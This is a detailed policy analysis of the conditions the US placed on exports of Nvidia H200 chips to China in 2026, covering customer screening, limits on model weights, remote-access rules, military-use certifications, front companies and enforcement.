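3. Barred parties will not get remote access, directly or indirectly, to any "algorithm" trained on the chips.

Model weights are the numbers an AI model learns in training. Anyone with a copy of them can run the model on other hardware. Without the second commitment, a cloud company could bar a military customer from using its H200s but still give that customer a finished model. The third commitment covers customers who use a model over a network without getting a copy, assuming BIS meant "algorithm" to include the whole model.

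The word "or" makes the second commitment ambiguous. Read literally, the commitment could require both disclosure on the license and authorization from BIS for a transfer. Flanagan, Strosnider and colleagues (2026), lawyers at Covington, interpret it as allowing transfers to anyone included in the license or another BIS authorization. Their reading is more practical, because listing a customer on the license would otherwise achieve very little.

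BIS also left it unclear who has to make these commitments. The exporter verifies them for "the ultimate consignee or any Infrastructure-as-a-Service end user". A customer that trains a model on rented chips normally controls the weights, so a commitment from the cloud company alone would leave many transfers uncovered. But if every customer has to make the commitments, Nvidia must vouch for thousands of companies it has no contract with.

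Paragraph (vii) may not apply to a company that uses all its chips itself. DeepSeek, for example, mainly develops its own models and offers them to users over a network, which is not normally called infrastructure as a service (IaaS). BIS's introduction refers to IaaS "including AI model training and inference", which an official could cite to argue for a wider meaning. Under the ordinary meaning, the limits on weights would apply to Alibaba, which has a large cloud business, but not to a developer that trained an equally powerful model on its own H200s.

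### A cloud company with 5,000 customers

Suppose a Chinese cloud company buys 10,000 H200s and plans to rent them to 5,000 customers. Paragraph (vi) covers remote users located in China, Macau, Russia, Iran, North Korea, Cuba, Belarus or Venezuela, and companies elsewhere with their headquarters or ultimate parent in one of those places. It applies as follows:

| User | On the list? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
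| A startup in Shenzhen | Yes | Located in China |
| A German carmaker's subsidiary in Beijing | Yes | Located in China |
| A Chinese-owned online shop in Brazil | Yes | Ultimate parent in China |
| A Brazilian-owned online shop in Brazil | No | No link to the eight places |
| Someone using the Shenzhen startup's chatbot | Probably not | Uses the startup's software but does not rent computing power |

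Most customers of a Chinese cloud company are likely to be Chinese, so the list could contain nearly all 5,000. There is no minimum amount of use, so even a student in Shanghai who rents one H200 for an afternoon belongs on the list.

BIS asks only for a list of the users, not who owns them or what they plan to do. Officials could quickly spot a user that is on the Entity List, the Commerce Department's list of foreign parties that usually cannot get US exports. They would have more trouble spotting a front company among 5,000 names.

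The list covers only the intended users of the licensed chips, and a cloud company may not know in advance who they will be. If it gives each customer whichever suitable chip is free, almost any customer could end up using an H200. The company could solve this by reserving its H200s for a few large customers or by using them all for its own products. Either would keep the list short, but smaller companies would lose access to the chips.

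#### When a new customer signs up

Paragraph (vi) does not require updates to the list. On a literal reading, a customer that signed up the day after the chips left the United States could use them without BIS seeing its name. The cloud company's own screening would be the only check on that customer.

The limit on model weights restricts new customers more. A customer who joined after BIS granted the license is not "previously disclosed", so the cloud company would need authorization before transferring weights to them. If letting customers download models they trained counts as a transfer, a new customer could rent the chips and train a model but could not download it without authorization. BIS probably did not intend this for ordinary businesses, but the text can be read this way.

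Asking BIS about each new customer would be impractical. If the cloud company gained 50 customers a month, it would send BIS 600 requests a year, six times the number of extra applications BIS expected from the whole rule. BIS could avoid this with different license terms, such as a quarterly update of the list or advance permission for certain kinds of customer.

#### When a customer publishes its model

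If a customer trains a model on the H200s and publishes its weights, as Alibaba and DeepSeek have done with many of their models, anyone can download and run it, including China's armed forces.

Publishing the model's weights appears to breach the second commitment, because the people who download them are not on the license and BIS has not authorized the transfer. It may also breach the third, if it indirectly gives barred parties access to the model.

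The customer could reply that publishing the weights is not a "transfer" to an "end user", because that means sending them to a particular recipient, and that the EAR generally do not control software that anyone may download freely. But a license can restrict more than the general rules do, and the customer's reading would oddly let it give the weights to everyone but not to one undisclosed company.

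The literal reading therefore seems stronger, and would prevent developers from publishing models trained on rented H200s unless BIS agreed. It would be difficult to apply, because BIS could easily see that a company had published a model, but not which chips it had used for training. A developer with access to both H200s and Huawei chips could say it had trained the model on the Huawei chips. BIS also did not specify whether the limit applies when only a small part of the training was done on H200s. If BIS proved a breach, it could revoke the license but could not recall the published weights.

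### The dispute over the terms

The United States told Nvidia around the third week of January 2026 that it would approve H200 sales to ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. Two weeks later there was still no deal. An unnamed source in The Standard's *Nvidia's AI chip sale to ByteDance hinges on conditions set by Trump* said Nvidia had not accepted the know-your-customer (KYC) requirement "as now drafted", along with other conditions.

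Nvidia disputed the emphasis on screening. A spokesperson said that "KYC is not the issue" but that conditions had to be "commercially practical", or customers would turn to foreign alternatives. Nvidia also described itself as an intermediary that could not accept or reject conditions on its own. That is fair as far as the KYC terms go, because the Chinese buyer would have to carry them out. But Nvidia also had its own reasons to object, since it wanted the sale and would have to vouch for the buyer.

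The two sides could bargain because BIS usually shows an applicant the proposed terms before issuing a license. A former Commerce official told Reuters that Commerce first agrees on the terms with the Departments of State, Defense and Energy, then sends them to the applicant, who may suggest changes. The other departments must agree to any changes, so one of them can hold up a compromise that Commerce would accept.

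The State Department was the main obstacle to the sales that February, according to a Financial Times report in The Standard's *Nvidia AI chip sales to China stalled by US security review*. Commerce had finished its analysis, but State wanted tougher restrictions on how China could use the chips. Chinese customers were waiting to place orders until they knew whether they would get licenses and on what terms.

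On February 10, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told a congressional hearing that Commerce had worked out "very detailed" terms with the State Department and that Nvidia "must live with" them, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Nvidia must live with guardrails around its AI chip sales to China* (2026). Asked whether the Chinese could be trusted to respect the restrictions, he deferred to President Trump.

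BIS had granted licenses by May, so the parties had settled on some version of the terms, but it is not publicly known whether the government softened the KYC requirement to reach agreement. The quantity terms became stricter during the talks. The licenses limited each customer to 75,000 chips, a cap officials had been considering in March, according to Reuters sources quoted in The Standard. Nvidia later said its approvals came with strict conditions, but this is weak evidence that they did, because the company was defending itself against criticism of the sales.

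The licenses also let approved customers buy through intermediaries, and Lenovo confirmed that it was one of these intermediaries. This adds a step between Nvidia and the companies whose security it has to describe. Paragraph (vi) partly allows for this by letting the exporter get the list of remote users from any party to the transaction that knows who they are.

### Whether Chinese law allows the disclosures

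A Chinese cloud company that complied would be giving an American company, and through it the US government, a list of its customers. Several Chinese laws could get in the way:

- The **Data Security Law** of 2021 forbids giving data stored in China to foreign law enforcement bodies without official approval. BIS both grants licenses and enforces export law, so a cautious company would probably ask first, even if it sent the list through Nvidia.
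- The **Personal Information Protection Law**, from the same year, restricts sending personal data abroad and often requires the person's separate consent. This matters for customers who are individuals.
- The **law on state secrets** could cover the names of some government customers, or details of how a company protects a sensitive site.
- The **Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law**, also from 2021, forbids helping to carry out foreign measures that discriminate against Chinese companies. A company on the Entity List that was refused H200 time could try to sue the cloud company under it.

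None of these laws clearly prohibits everything that BIS asks for. A description of screening procedures that names no customers would be fairly safe. The list of remote users is riskier, as is turning away Chinese customers because of an American list. Large Chinese companies would be unlikely to go ahead without at least informal consent from Beijing.

Beijing could address the issue in its own conditions for H200 imports, which it was setting at the same time. It also had a reason to object, because a list of who uses advanced chips in China would be valuable to US intelligence agencies, whatever BIS wanted it for. The Institute for Security and Technology argues that stricter KYC terms increase such concerns and encourage a country to rely on its own computing power. The terms could therefore undermine one of the main arguments for the sales, which is that they would keep Chinese companies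 on American technology.

### The November 2026 rule on remote access

The conditions in the January rule do not cover chips in other countries. A Chinese company that could not buy Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips could still rent them from a data center in Malaysia. Singapore-based Megaspeed provided computing power to Chinese companies from data centers in Southeast Asia, and US authorities were investigating whether it had also diverted restricted chips to China.

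The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) filed a new rule on November 16, and it took effect on November 19. Unusually, the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the rule, according to BIS's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had said he was frustrated with Commerce's delay in restricting exports to Megaspeed.

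Under the new rule, BIS requires a license for chips that someone knowingly sends to a data center serving Chinese companies above the threshold of 758 H200s or 334 Blackwell B200s. The rule still does not treat renting by itself as an export.

The requirement also applies if a data center later changes its customers. A data center in Thailand that bought chips for local companies would need a license before renting more than the threshold amount to Chinese companies. Data centers already above the threshold have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get a license if they want to continue. Those that do not "face future export restrictions".

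The new rule differs from the H200 conditions in several ways:

| | H200 conditions, January 2026 | Remote-access rule, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Main target | Chips that go to China | Chips in other countries |
| Chips | H200 and similar or weaker | Advanced AI chips in general, including Blackwell |
| Users restricted | Military users and other barred parties | Any company based in or owned from China, Macau or a country under a US arms embargo |
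| Minimum size | None | Combined TPP above 12 million |
| Exempt uses | None | Commercial recommender systems, such as those that suggest products or videos |
| Who may need a license | The exporter | The exporter, or the data center's owner or operator |

The November rule is stricter about who the customers are. Under the January rule, an ordinary Chinese company may rent H200s in Shanghai unless it is a barred party. Under the November rule, a data center in Malaysia needs a license to rent 1,000 H200s to the same company. BIS reviews these applications case by case, so the new rule is not a complete ban. Broadband Breakfast's *Treasury Secretary Says No Further Restrictions are Needed for Nvidia Chip Exports* (2026) quotes Bessent saying remote access "has been curtailed", which is more accurate than the headlines about blocking it.

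The January rule is stricter in that it has no size threshold for users and limits the transfer of model weights. The November rule instead removed a Biden-era EAR category for AI model weights that BIS had never enforced.

A threshold also gives companies a reason to split their work. Morrison Foerster explains that BIS adds up the computing power of "linked data centers", which share resources and work as a unit. A Chinese company might therefore rent 700 H200s at each of ten unconnected data centers, or 7,000 altogether, without passing the threshold at any of them. This would be slower and less convenient than one large cluster, but the Institute for Security and Technology warned in February that companies could divide some kinds of work this way. A group of its experts suggested that a threshold might have to be ten times lower to catch a job split among about ten clusters.

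The November rule may also close part of a gap in the January rule. BIS applies it to data centers "wherever located", which, read literally, includes China. If a Chinese company bought H200s for its own use and later began renting more than 758 of them to other Chinese companies, it would appear to need a new license. The January rule has no such requirement, although an individual license might.

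The Institute for Security and Technology also predicted that if the United States restricted cloud access while China could still get somewhat older chips, Chinese companies would try to buy more of those chips, legally or through smugglers. The November rule therefore made the H200 more attractive to Chinese buyers in the same week that Nvidia announced it would stop shipping the chip.

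## The pledge of no military use

Under paragraph (dd)(1)(iv) of the January rule, an American exporter of H200s must confirm that the chips are not for China's armed forces, its military intelligence services or weapons of mass destruction, and that no barred party will be able to use them. The paragraph does not require a promise from China's government or a signature from the Chinese buyer.

### What the exporter confirms

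The paragraph contains four statements:

1. The chips are not for a "military end use" or a "military-intelligence end use", or for a user of either kind.
2. They are not for work on nuclear, missile, chemical or biological weapons, or for anyone who does such work.
3. No party to the transaction is on the Entity List or under certain US financial sanctions.
4. No listed, sanctioned, military or military-intelligence user will get remote access to the chips.

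An exporter can check the third statement in minutes by comparing names with published lists. The other statements depend on what the buyer does after delivery. Nvidia, for example, cannot know who will log in to a cluster in Hangzhou next year. The Bureau of Industry and Security did not add words such as "to the best of the exporter's knowledge", so on a strict reading the exporter is vouching for the future conduct of people it does not know.

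In practice, the exporter faces the most risk if it knew or should have known that the pledge was false. Criminal penalties under US export law require a willful violation, so an exporter deceived by its customer would have a strong defense. The exporter therefore has a reason to question the customer, but also a reason to avoid getting some answers in writing, since they could show what it knew.

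### Where the military line runs

Sections 744.21 and 744.22 of the EAR define the key terms. **Military end use** means building an item into military equipment, or using it to support the development, production, operation, maintenance or repair of such equipment. Military equipment here means goods on the US Munitions List (the State Department's list of weapons and defense articles) and less sensitive military goods that the EAR cover.

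A **military end user** is any part of the armed services, the national guard or the national police, or a government intelligence or reconnaissance organization. The term also covers any person or company whose activities are intended to support military end uses. A **military-intelligence end user** is an intelligence or reconnaissance organization of the armed services or national guard, and a **military-intelligence end use** is work on military equipment meant to support such an organization.

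Either the use or the user is enough to put a sale on the wrong side of the line:

| Hypothetical buyer of H200s | Military under the EAR? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| An aircraft maker that simulates airflow over a new fighter jet | Yes | The chips support the development of military equipment |
| An airline that forecasts ticket sales | No | Neither the use nor the user is military |
| An army hospital that analyzes X-rays | Yes | The hospital belongs to the armed services |
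| A private hospital that analyzes X-rays | No | Neither the use nor the user is military |
| A carmaker that trains a driving system for family cars and also builds army trucks | Arguably | Its truck business may make the whole company a military end user |
| A software company that translates documents for the army | Unclear | Its work may not support any military equipment |

The carmaker is a hard case because the definition sets no minimum share of military business. On a strict reading, one army contract could disqualify a large industrial group from buying chips for any purpose, while a looser reading counts only the division that does the military work. The choice of reading matters a great deal because many large companies in China sell something to the armed forces.

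The translation company illustrates a different problem. The definition of military use focuses on equipment, but much of what critics fear is the use of AI for planning, analysis and cyberattacks. The pledge clearly covers such work when the army does it on its own chips, because the army is a military end user. It is less clear whether the pledge covers the same work when a contractor does it.

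BIS publishes a Military End-User List of companies it has judged to fit the definition. The list is not exhaustive, so an exporter cannot clear a buyer simply because it is not listed.

### The Entity List and the 1260H list

The pledge does not mention the Defense Department's list of "Chinese military companies" that operate in the United States. Section 1260H of the defense policy law for 2021 requires the department to name these companies.

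| | Entity List | 1260H list |
|---|---|---|
| Who keeps it | The Commerce Department, through BIS | The Defense Department |
| Reason for listing | Activities contrary to US national security or foreign policy | Ties to China's armed forces or contribution to its defense industry |
| Main effect | Exports to the company need a license, which BIS usually refuses | The Defense Department may not buy from the company |
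| Effect on an H200 application | The exporter cannot truthfully make the pledge | No automatic effect |

Some companies, such as Huawei, have been on both lists, but Tencent is only on the Defense Department's 1260H list. The department added Tencent in January 2025, and Tencent called this a mistake. BIS later approved it as a buyer of H200s. The approval did not conflict with the pledge, because a company on the 1260H list is barred only if it also meets the EAR's definition of a military end user.

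The two departments apply different tests, so one can consider a company a "Chinese military company" while the other considers it an acceptable customer. Congress defined a Chinese military company broadly enough to include some civilian companies that contribute to the defense industry through research ties or state programs. Under the EAR, the test is whether a company's activities are intended to support work on military equipment.

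The rule does not automatically disqualify companies on the Defense Department's own list. The department can object to such a buyer when it reviews an application, but it would have to argue the case each time, whereas a company on the Entity List is disqualified from the start.

BIS also puts companies on the Entity List for human rights abuses, sanctions evasion and other activities, so the pledge excludes some buyers with no known military role. It still allows some buyers that the Defense Department calls military.

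### Subsidiaries and part-owned companies

The Entity List restrictions apply when a listed company is the purchaser, an intermediary, the recipient or the end user. Owning one of these parties does not make a company a party to the transaction, so BIS long treated a legally separate subsidiary of a listed company as unlisted, although it expected exporters to see the connection as a warning sign.

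BIS dealt with the problem by naming subsidiaries individually. In March 2025, it added 80 entities to the list, including subsidiaries of Inspur, a large Chinese server maker that BIS had listed in 2023. Tom's Hardware's *US expands China trade blacklist, closes subsidiary loopholes* described the change as closing a critical loophole.

Inspur's California-based subsidiary, Aivres, stayed off the list. *The New York Times* reported in September 2026 that Aivres had exported at least $5.6 billion of advanced technology between April 2024 and February 2026, including more than $3 billion of servers with Nvidia's Blackwell chips. According to IANS's *How blacklisted Chinese firm gained access to America's latest AI chip tech* (2026), Inspur renamed its California operation after BIS listed the parent, but the operation kept the same offices and workforce.

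Summaries of the investigation differ on where the servers ended up. IANS wrote that they went through Southeast Asia to China. Asia Times wrote that they went to Southeast Asia and served Chinese customers, including ByteDance and Alibaba, which they could have done remotely from data centers in the region. The January rule did not cover these sales in either case, but they show how much business a listed company can do through a subsidiary with a different name.

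BIS had tried a general solution on September 29, 2025, with its 50 percent rule. The rule extends the Entity List restrictions to companies in which listed parties own at least half, as Caixin Global (2025) reported. It adds together the stakes of all listed owners, so if one listed company owned 30 percent of a startup and another owned 25 percent, the startup would face the same restrictions as its owners without BIS having to name it.

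BIS suspended the 50 percent rule for one year on November 10, 2025, as part of a trade truce with China. Unless BIS extended the suspension, the rule came back into force on November 10, 2026. The suspension was already in effect when the January rule began, so BIS granted the early H200 licenses without applying the 50 percent rule.

The 50 percent rule would not have covered every connection anyway. It is based on ownership, so it does not apply to a company in which a listed firm holds a 49 percent stake, or to one that belongs personally to a listed firm's executives or business partners.

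### The approved companies with empty offices

*The New York Times* visited Chinese companies that BIS had approved to buy or handle H200s and found two with no visible presence at their listed addresses.

The newspaper reported in September 2026 that one of them, Maginfra, had an apparently unused office. On November 7 it reported on the other, New Matrix, which BIS had approved to assemble H200s into AI servers. According to the summary in Times of AI's *NYT* (2026), New Matrix was 17 months old, and its listed address, in an industrial park on the edge of Beijing, was a bare space with wires hanging from the ceiling. The company was not in the building directory, and the property managers had no record of it. New Matrix did not respond to the newspaper.

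The evidence for the two companies' ties to the Entity List is less direct. Two of New Matrix's main owners also appear in Chinese corporate records for companies connected to Wise Road, a private equity firm that BIS added to the list in 2024, and to its founder, Li Bin. Two analysts told the newspaper that New Matrix may be a front for firms associated with Wise Road. Analysts also linked Maginfra to Inspur. The government has not announced a finding against either company.

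The offices may have an innocent explanation. A young company may register at one address and work at another, and a business that assembles servers needs a workshop more than an office. But the exporter also has to describe physical security at the buyer's site. If New Matrix was to receive the chips, the exporter should have told BIS where they would be and who would guard them. An empty registered address does not prove that this information was false, but a single visit would have revealed the discrepancy.

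A shared owner would not necessarily make the exporter's pledge false either. Neither New Matrix nor Maginfra was reported to be on the Entity List, and personal ties to a listed firm do not put a company on it. But if New Matrix were buying for Wise Road, Wise Road would be the real purchaser and the pledge would be false. Whether the sale was allowed therefore depends on who controls New Matrix, which would be hidden if it were a front company.

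If proven, the alleged tie to Inspur would be more direct evidence of a military risk than the one to Wise Road. BIS listed Inspur for acquiring American goods in support of China's military modernization. It listed Wise Road over efforts to acquire foreign semiconductor companies and move their technology to China.

*The New York Times* also found that other approved companies, including Zhejiang Yindun Cloud Technology and Shanghai Jiatang, have ownership ties to Chinese military suppliers. People familiar with the approvals told the newspaper that BIS had cleared roughly two dozen companies. Most of the publicly named companies are well known, such as Baidu, BYD and Tesla's Shanghai operation, so the doubtful cases may be a minority. They matter more than their number suggests if some of them assemble or pass on chips for others.

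A BIS spokesman replied that the bureau carefully reviews every application for national security risks. He added that BIS had imposed $324 million in penalties for export violations in 2025 and hired more than 90 enforcement officers in 2026. He did not explain how New Matrix had passed the review, and the penalties predate the January rule.

Liza Tobin, a former China director at the White House National Security Council, told the newspaper that she had "a ton of concerns" about whether the Commerce Department and Nvidia were doing enough to ensure that buyers followed the license terms, according to Tom's Hardware's *Two Chinese companies cleared to buy banned Nvidia AI chips*. The reporters relied on corporate records and a visit to the address. BIS and Nvidia could have done the same, so they do not seem to have lacked access to the information in this case.

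### Whether China's military wants Nvidia's chips

Nvidia's spokesman, John Rizzo, told *The New York Times* that "it makes no sense for the Chinese military to depend on American technology." He added that China had strictly limited H200 imports in favor of domestic chips.

An army that builds its weapons around foreign chips risks losing its supply in a crisis, and Chinese authorities have already questioned Nvidia about possible tracking and remote-control functions. A Chinese military planner who can get Huawei chips therefore has good reason to prefer them.

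Procurement records nevertheless show that institutions with close military ties keep buying Nvidia's products. Reuters reviewed 26 Chinese procurement and corporate records from 2026 for *Chinese university bought chips despite U.S. blacklist* (November 2026). The main example was Northwestern Polytechnical University in Xi'an, which does research related to military aircraft, missiles and satellites. The university has been on the Entity List since 2001 and is one of the "Seven Sons of National Defense", a group of universities with a history of defense research.

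The university made several relevant deals in 2026:

| Month | Product or service | Price in yuan | Stated purpose or buyer |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | Two seven-month rentals of servers with eight H200s each | 441,700 and 441,000 | Cybersecurity school, for fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, two ways of training AI models |
| April | Computing services on at least 24 A100s | 375,000 | Simulations of structures and fluids |
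| October | Two H200s | 874,700 | Management school |

The university also rented servers with A100 and A800 chips. Beihang University, another of the Seven Sons, bought four A800s in April.

The purchase for the management school was probably the least useful to the armed forces, but the pledge would still have ruled it out. The Entity List bars the university because of what it is, regardless of how it plans to use a particular chip. The fluid simulations are more suggestive of military use, since engineers use them to design aircraft and missiles, though also cars and bridges.

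None of these records shows that an H200 exported under the January rule reached the university. They contain little about where the chips came from or where the rented servers were. The January rentals almost certainly did not rely on licensed exports to China, because Nvidia had not sold any H200s there by late February. The October chips could have come from a licensed shipment, but their price suggests otherwise. The university paid about $61,500 for each, more than twice the $27,000 that Nvidia reportedly planned to charge Chinese customers. A markup like that would be expected if the chips were scarce and had been resold several times.

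The ban on remote access matters because renting chips can cost much less than buying them. The university rented at least sixteen chips for seven months for about the cost of buying two.

Other researchers have found the same pattern. An earlier Reuters review of more than 100 tenders and academic papers showed that Chinese buyers were getting H200s on the gray market before Beijing had decided whether to allow legal imports (LexisNexis, *How Chinese entities are already using Nvidia’s powerful H200 AI chips*). Reuters expected strong demand from the defense industry and technology companies. Radio Free Asia's *US-sanctioned Jinan Supercomputing Center still gets Nvidia AI products* (2026) reported that a supercomputing center on the Entity List was still obtaining Nvidia products in November. C4ADS (2026), a Washington nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, identified university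 purchases as one of the main ways restricted Nvidia chips reach China.

The quantities in the records are small, and a few dozen chips would not train a leading AI model. Most of the buyers are universities rather than military units. Civilian institutions such as Shenzhen University also bought restricted chips from domestic suppliers, so such a purchase is not in itself a sign of military work. But armed forces do not usually publish secret purchases, so public tenders probably understate military demand.

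Rizzo's argument is stronger for weapons in service than for research. A laboratory can train a model on H200s and then run it on Chinese chips, so it can benefit from American technology without depending on it for long. The records show that researchers with military ties want Nvidia's chips enough to pay a high price and buy them through little-known suppliers, but they do not show that China's armed forces rely on Nvidia.

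### Whether civil-military ties make the pledge empty

China's policy of military-civil fusion calls for companies, universities and the armed forces to share technology, people and facilities. Critics of the H200 sales argue that this makes any promise of civilian use worthless, because if the armed forces can call on a civilian company for help, they also have access to its chips. The National Intelligence Law of 2017 strengthens this argument by obliging organizations to support the state's intelligence work.

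Taken literally, this argument would rule out almost any sale of advanced technology to China, including many that the United States has allowed for decades. It also assumes that a policy has already been put into practice. Chinese technology companies have commercial reasons to avoid military work, since they could lose American suppliers and foreign customers if it were exposed. Tencent disputed its place on the 1260H list, which suggests that the label does harm.

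BIS evidently does not think military-civil fusion makes every Chinese company a military end user. If it did, no exporter could truthfully make the pledge, and BIS could not have approved two dozen companies.

Many organizations, however, do both civilian and military work. C4ADS's *AI Chips Fact Sheet* (2026) lists a tender for Nvidia networking equipment for medical AI and notes that Peking University has indirect ties to China's defense industry. An exporter could reasonably call such a purchase civilian, but the same equipment could serve a defense project at other times, and neither the exporter nor BIS would be able to tell from outside.

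An even harder case involves no deception. Suppose a Chinese company buys H200s, trains a model that recognizes vehicles in satellite pictures, and sells it to insurers. Two years later, the army buys the model. The exporter's pledge was honest, and the chips were arguably never "for" a military use. The limits on sharing trained models might not help either, because the company used its own chips instead of renting them out.

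The pledge gives BIS a clear reason to refuse exports to a university that openly does missile research, and grounds to punish an exporter that knowingly sells to one. It is much weaker against front companies, and it does little about civilian research that the armed forces later adopt, which is the main concern behind the argument about military-civil fusion.

BIS could reduce that last risk by requiring every buyer to promise not to supply military users with models trained on the chips. It could also bar companies on the 1260H list, though this would exclude Tencent and other large customers whose purchases the policy was meant to allow. Neither change would show BIS what a buyer did with its chips.

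## How the conditions are checked and enforced

The US government can check three of the five conditions from within the United States: the laboratory test, the volume cap and the supply of chips to US customers. The other two, the buyer's security and the ban on military use, depend mainly on what happens after delivery in China, and American inspectors need the Chinese government's permission to visit.

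| Condition | When someone can check it | Who can check it | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing | Before each shipment | The laboratory, then BIS | Laboratory certificate, published specifications |
| Volume cap | Before approval and at each export | BIS | Exporter's US sales records, export filings |
| US supply | Before approval and while shipments continue | BIS | Order books, delivery dates, factory plans |
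| Buyer's security | On paper before export, in practice only after delivery | The buyer, the exporter and, if Beijing agrees, BIS | Screening procedures, list of users, site visits |
| No military use | The buyer's identity before export, actual use only after delivery | The buyer, the exporter and, if Beijing agrees, BIS | Lists of barred parties, ownership records, computer logs, intelligence |

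At the moment of export, the government mainly checks the number of chips. The exporter files each shipment in the Automated Export System, a government database, so BIS can add up the chips sent under each license. Customs officers can also hold a shipment at the port. These checks would catch an exporter that shipped too many chips, but officers can't tell by looking at a box of H200s whether it is for a hospital or a missile laboratory.

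### The promise to "routinely confirm"

The January rule has one sentence on verification. In it, the Bureau of Industry and Security promises to "routinely confirm the accuracy of relevant elements" of the exporter's certifications, using any methods it considers appropriate.

The sentence gives BIS broad discretion but commits it to very little. BIS did not say what "routinely" means, which elements are relevant, or whether it would check them before or after approving a license. It could meet the commitment without ever visiting a buyer, by comparing the H200's stated computing power with Nvidia's data sheet for every application.

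"Any methods" also covers less in China than in the United States. BIS can demand an American exporter's records, which the exporter must keep for five years. It has no similar power over a cloud company in Shanghai. The January rule does not require the buyer to let inspectors into its facilities or show them its computer logs, though BIS could add such a requirement to an individual license.

### What the exporter risks by signing

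The law firm ArentFox Schiff counted "certification risk" among the January rule's burdens. Under section 764.2 of the EAR, an exporter may not make a false or misleading statement to BIS. Its certification also remains in effect after it signs, so it must tell BIS in writing immediately if it learns that a material fact has changed.

This duty partly fills a gap in the conditions on the buyer's security, which do not require updates to the list of remote users. If Nvidia learned that a buyer had begun renting H200s to an army contractor, it would have to report this even if the list was correct when filed. But the duty depends on what the exporter finds out, and the buyer has little reason to tell it.

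The Export Control Reform Act provides for civil and criminal penalties. The maximum civil penalty is twice the value of the unlawful transaction or about $374,000, whichever is higher, according to written testimony from David Peters, the head of export enforcement at BIS. A willful violation is a crime punishable by a fine of up to $1 million and, for individuals, up to 20 years in prison. BIS can also bar a company from exporting, which would hurt a large chipmaker far more than a fine.

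If an exporter lied to get a license for a $270 million sale (10,000 H200s at $27,000 each), the maximum civil penalty would be $540 million, assuming BIS counted a single violation. That is twice the value of the sale, but only about 0.6 percent of Nvidia's data center revenue in one quarter.

Peters (2026), in *Strengthening Export Control Enforcement*, told Congress that these penalties "are not enough to punish and deter bad actors". A simple calculation supports him. Let *g* be the profit on each dollar of sales and *p* the chance that BIS discovers the violation. If the only punishment is a fine of twice the sale, cheating pays whenever:

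*p* < *g* / 2

With a profit of 75 cents on the dollar, roughly Nvidia's overall gross margin, BIS would have to detect more than 37.5 percent of violations to make cheating unprofitable. Peters suggested at the hearing that penalties could start at four times the transaction's value, according to Lokmat Times' *US warns of AI chip smuggling fueling China's military push* (2026), which would lower that threshold to about 19 percent. The calculation leaves out prison, lost licenses and damage to the company's reputation, so it understates the deterrent for a company like Nvidia. It is much more accurate for a small reseller with little to lose.

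Mondaq's *BIS Budget Request FY2027* (2026) reports that Peters also asked Congress to give BIS more time to bring cases. The government generally has five years to seek civil penalties. Exporters can also discard their records after five years, so a military project discovered in 2032 could be hard to trace to a false statement from 2026.

Revoking a license, or treating it as void because of a false statement, stops further shipments but does not bring back chips already in China.

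### When the buyer breaks its word

Suppose Nvidia carefully vets a cloud company in Shenzhen and sends it 5,000 H200s. A year later, the cloud company rents 500 of them to a university on the Entity List.

Nvidia would be safe from criminal charges if it did not know that a barred party had remote access to the chips. It could still face a civil penalty, because BIS does not generally have to prove intent in a civil case and Nvidia certified without qualification that no barred party would get such access. A large fine would be unlikely, because BIS considers how careful a company was and whether it reported the problem itself. Once Nvidia found out, it would have to inform BIS, and any further shipment to that customer would be a knowing violation.

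Whether the cloud company broke US law depends on how BIS wrote the license. Under part 750 of the EAR, the exporter is responsible for a license's terms except those directed at someone else, which it must pass on to that party in writing. If BIS directed the ban on remote access at the cloud company, the cloud company violated the license. If the ban appeared only in Nvidia's certification, the cloud company may have broken only a promise to Nvidia, since BIS does not treat renting out remote access as an export.

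In either case, the United States could not easily collect a fine from a company with no American assets, or arrest its managers in China. BIS's strongest penalty would be to add the company to the Entity List, which would cut it off from future American chips but leave it with the 5,000 chips it already had. The university is already on the list, so it would lose only its access.

BIS can therefore most easily punish the American exporter, even when the exporter did the least wrong. This gives exporters a reason to watch their customers. BIS has used such pressure before, when it fined Exyte Management $1.5 million for failing to prevent transfers within a country to companies on the Entity List. A fine that size would be minor for a seller of AI chips.

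### Inspecting chips in China

An end-use check is a visit by US officials to a foreign company that buys controlled American goods. Officials make some visits before BIS decides on a license application, to confirm that the buyer exists and has a plausible use for the goods. They make others after delivery, when an officer looks for the goods, compares them with the shipping documents and asks how the buyer uses them.

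Visits work well for large machines that stay in one place but are less informative for AI chips. At eight chips per server, a buyer with 75,000 H200s would have more than 9,000 servers, so an officer could inspect only a sample. The officer could confirm that those servers were there, but would need the buyer's logs to check who had logged in to them the week before, and the buyer could edit those logs.

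American officials have no legal authority in China. Under a 2004 understanding, China's Ministry of Commerce arranges their checks on buyers, so the buyer learns of them in advance and Beijing can stop them by not answering. Matthew Axelrod, who ran export enforcement under President Biden, said China had allowed no checks for more than two years before October 2022, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Enforcement of China Export Restrictions a Top Priority, Senate Hears*. After that, BIS completed more than 90 checks.

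Under a policy Axelrod issued on October 7, 2022, BIS began to put a company on its Unverified List if the company's government had prevented a check for 60 days. The list names companies whose honesty BIS has been unable to confirm, and exporters must take extra steps before selling to them. If another 60 days passed without a check, BIS would begin to move the company to the Entity List. Kurland (2024), a senior BIS enforcement official, told senators that BIS added 63 parties to the Unverified List in 2023, including 31 in China that had failed to schedule timely checks.

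The same threat should work on H200 buyers, since a company on the Entity List cannot qualify for the chips, but only if Beijing believes that BIS would carry it out. As of July 2026, BIS had not added any companies to the Entity List for eight months. Legis1 (2026), a congressional news service, linked this freeze to the trade truce with China. Listing Alibaba or Tencent over a missed inspection would have endangered the truce.

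Members of Congress asked Peters in February 2026 whether China was delaying checks again. According to Lokmat Times, he said he had "not yet seen evidence" of long delays, though he agreed that a year-long delay would be unreasonable. Nvidia had not yet sold any H200s to China, so his answer is not evidence about access to H200 buyers.

### How much BIS can do

BIS had only 11 export control officers abroad in 2025, according to *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119-33*, a proposed amendment to the defense bill by Kamlager-Dove (2026), a California Democrat in the House. Officers carried out more than 1,400 checks in 60 countries in fiscal year 2024, or about 127 each if there were also 11 of them that year. BIS processed more than 45,000 license applications in 2024, more than 30 for every check.

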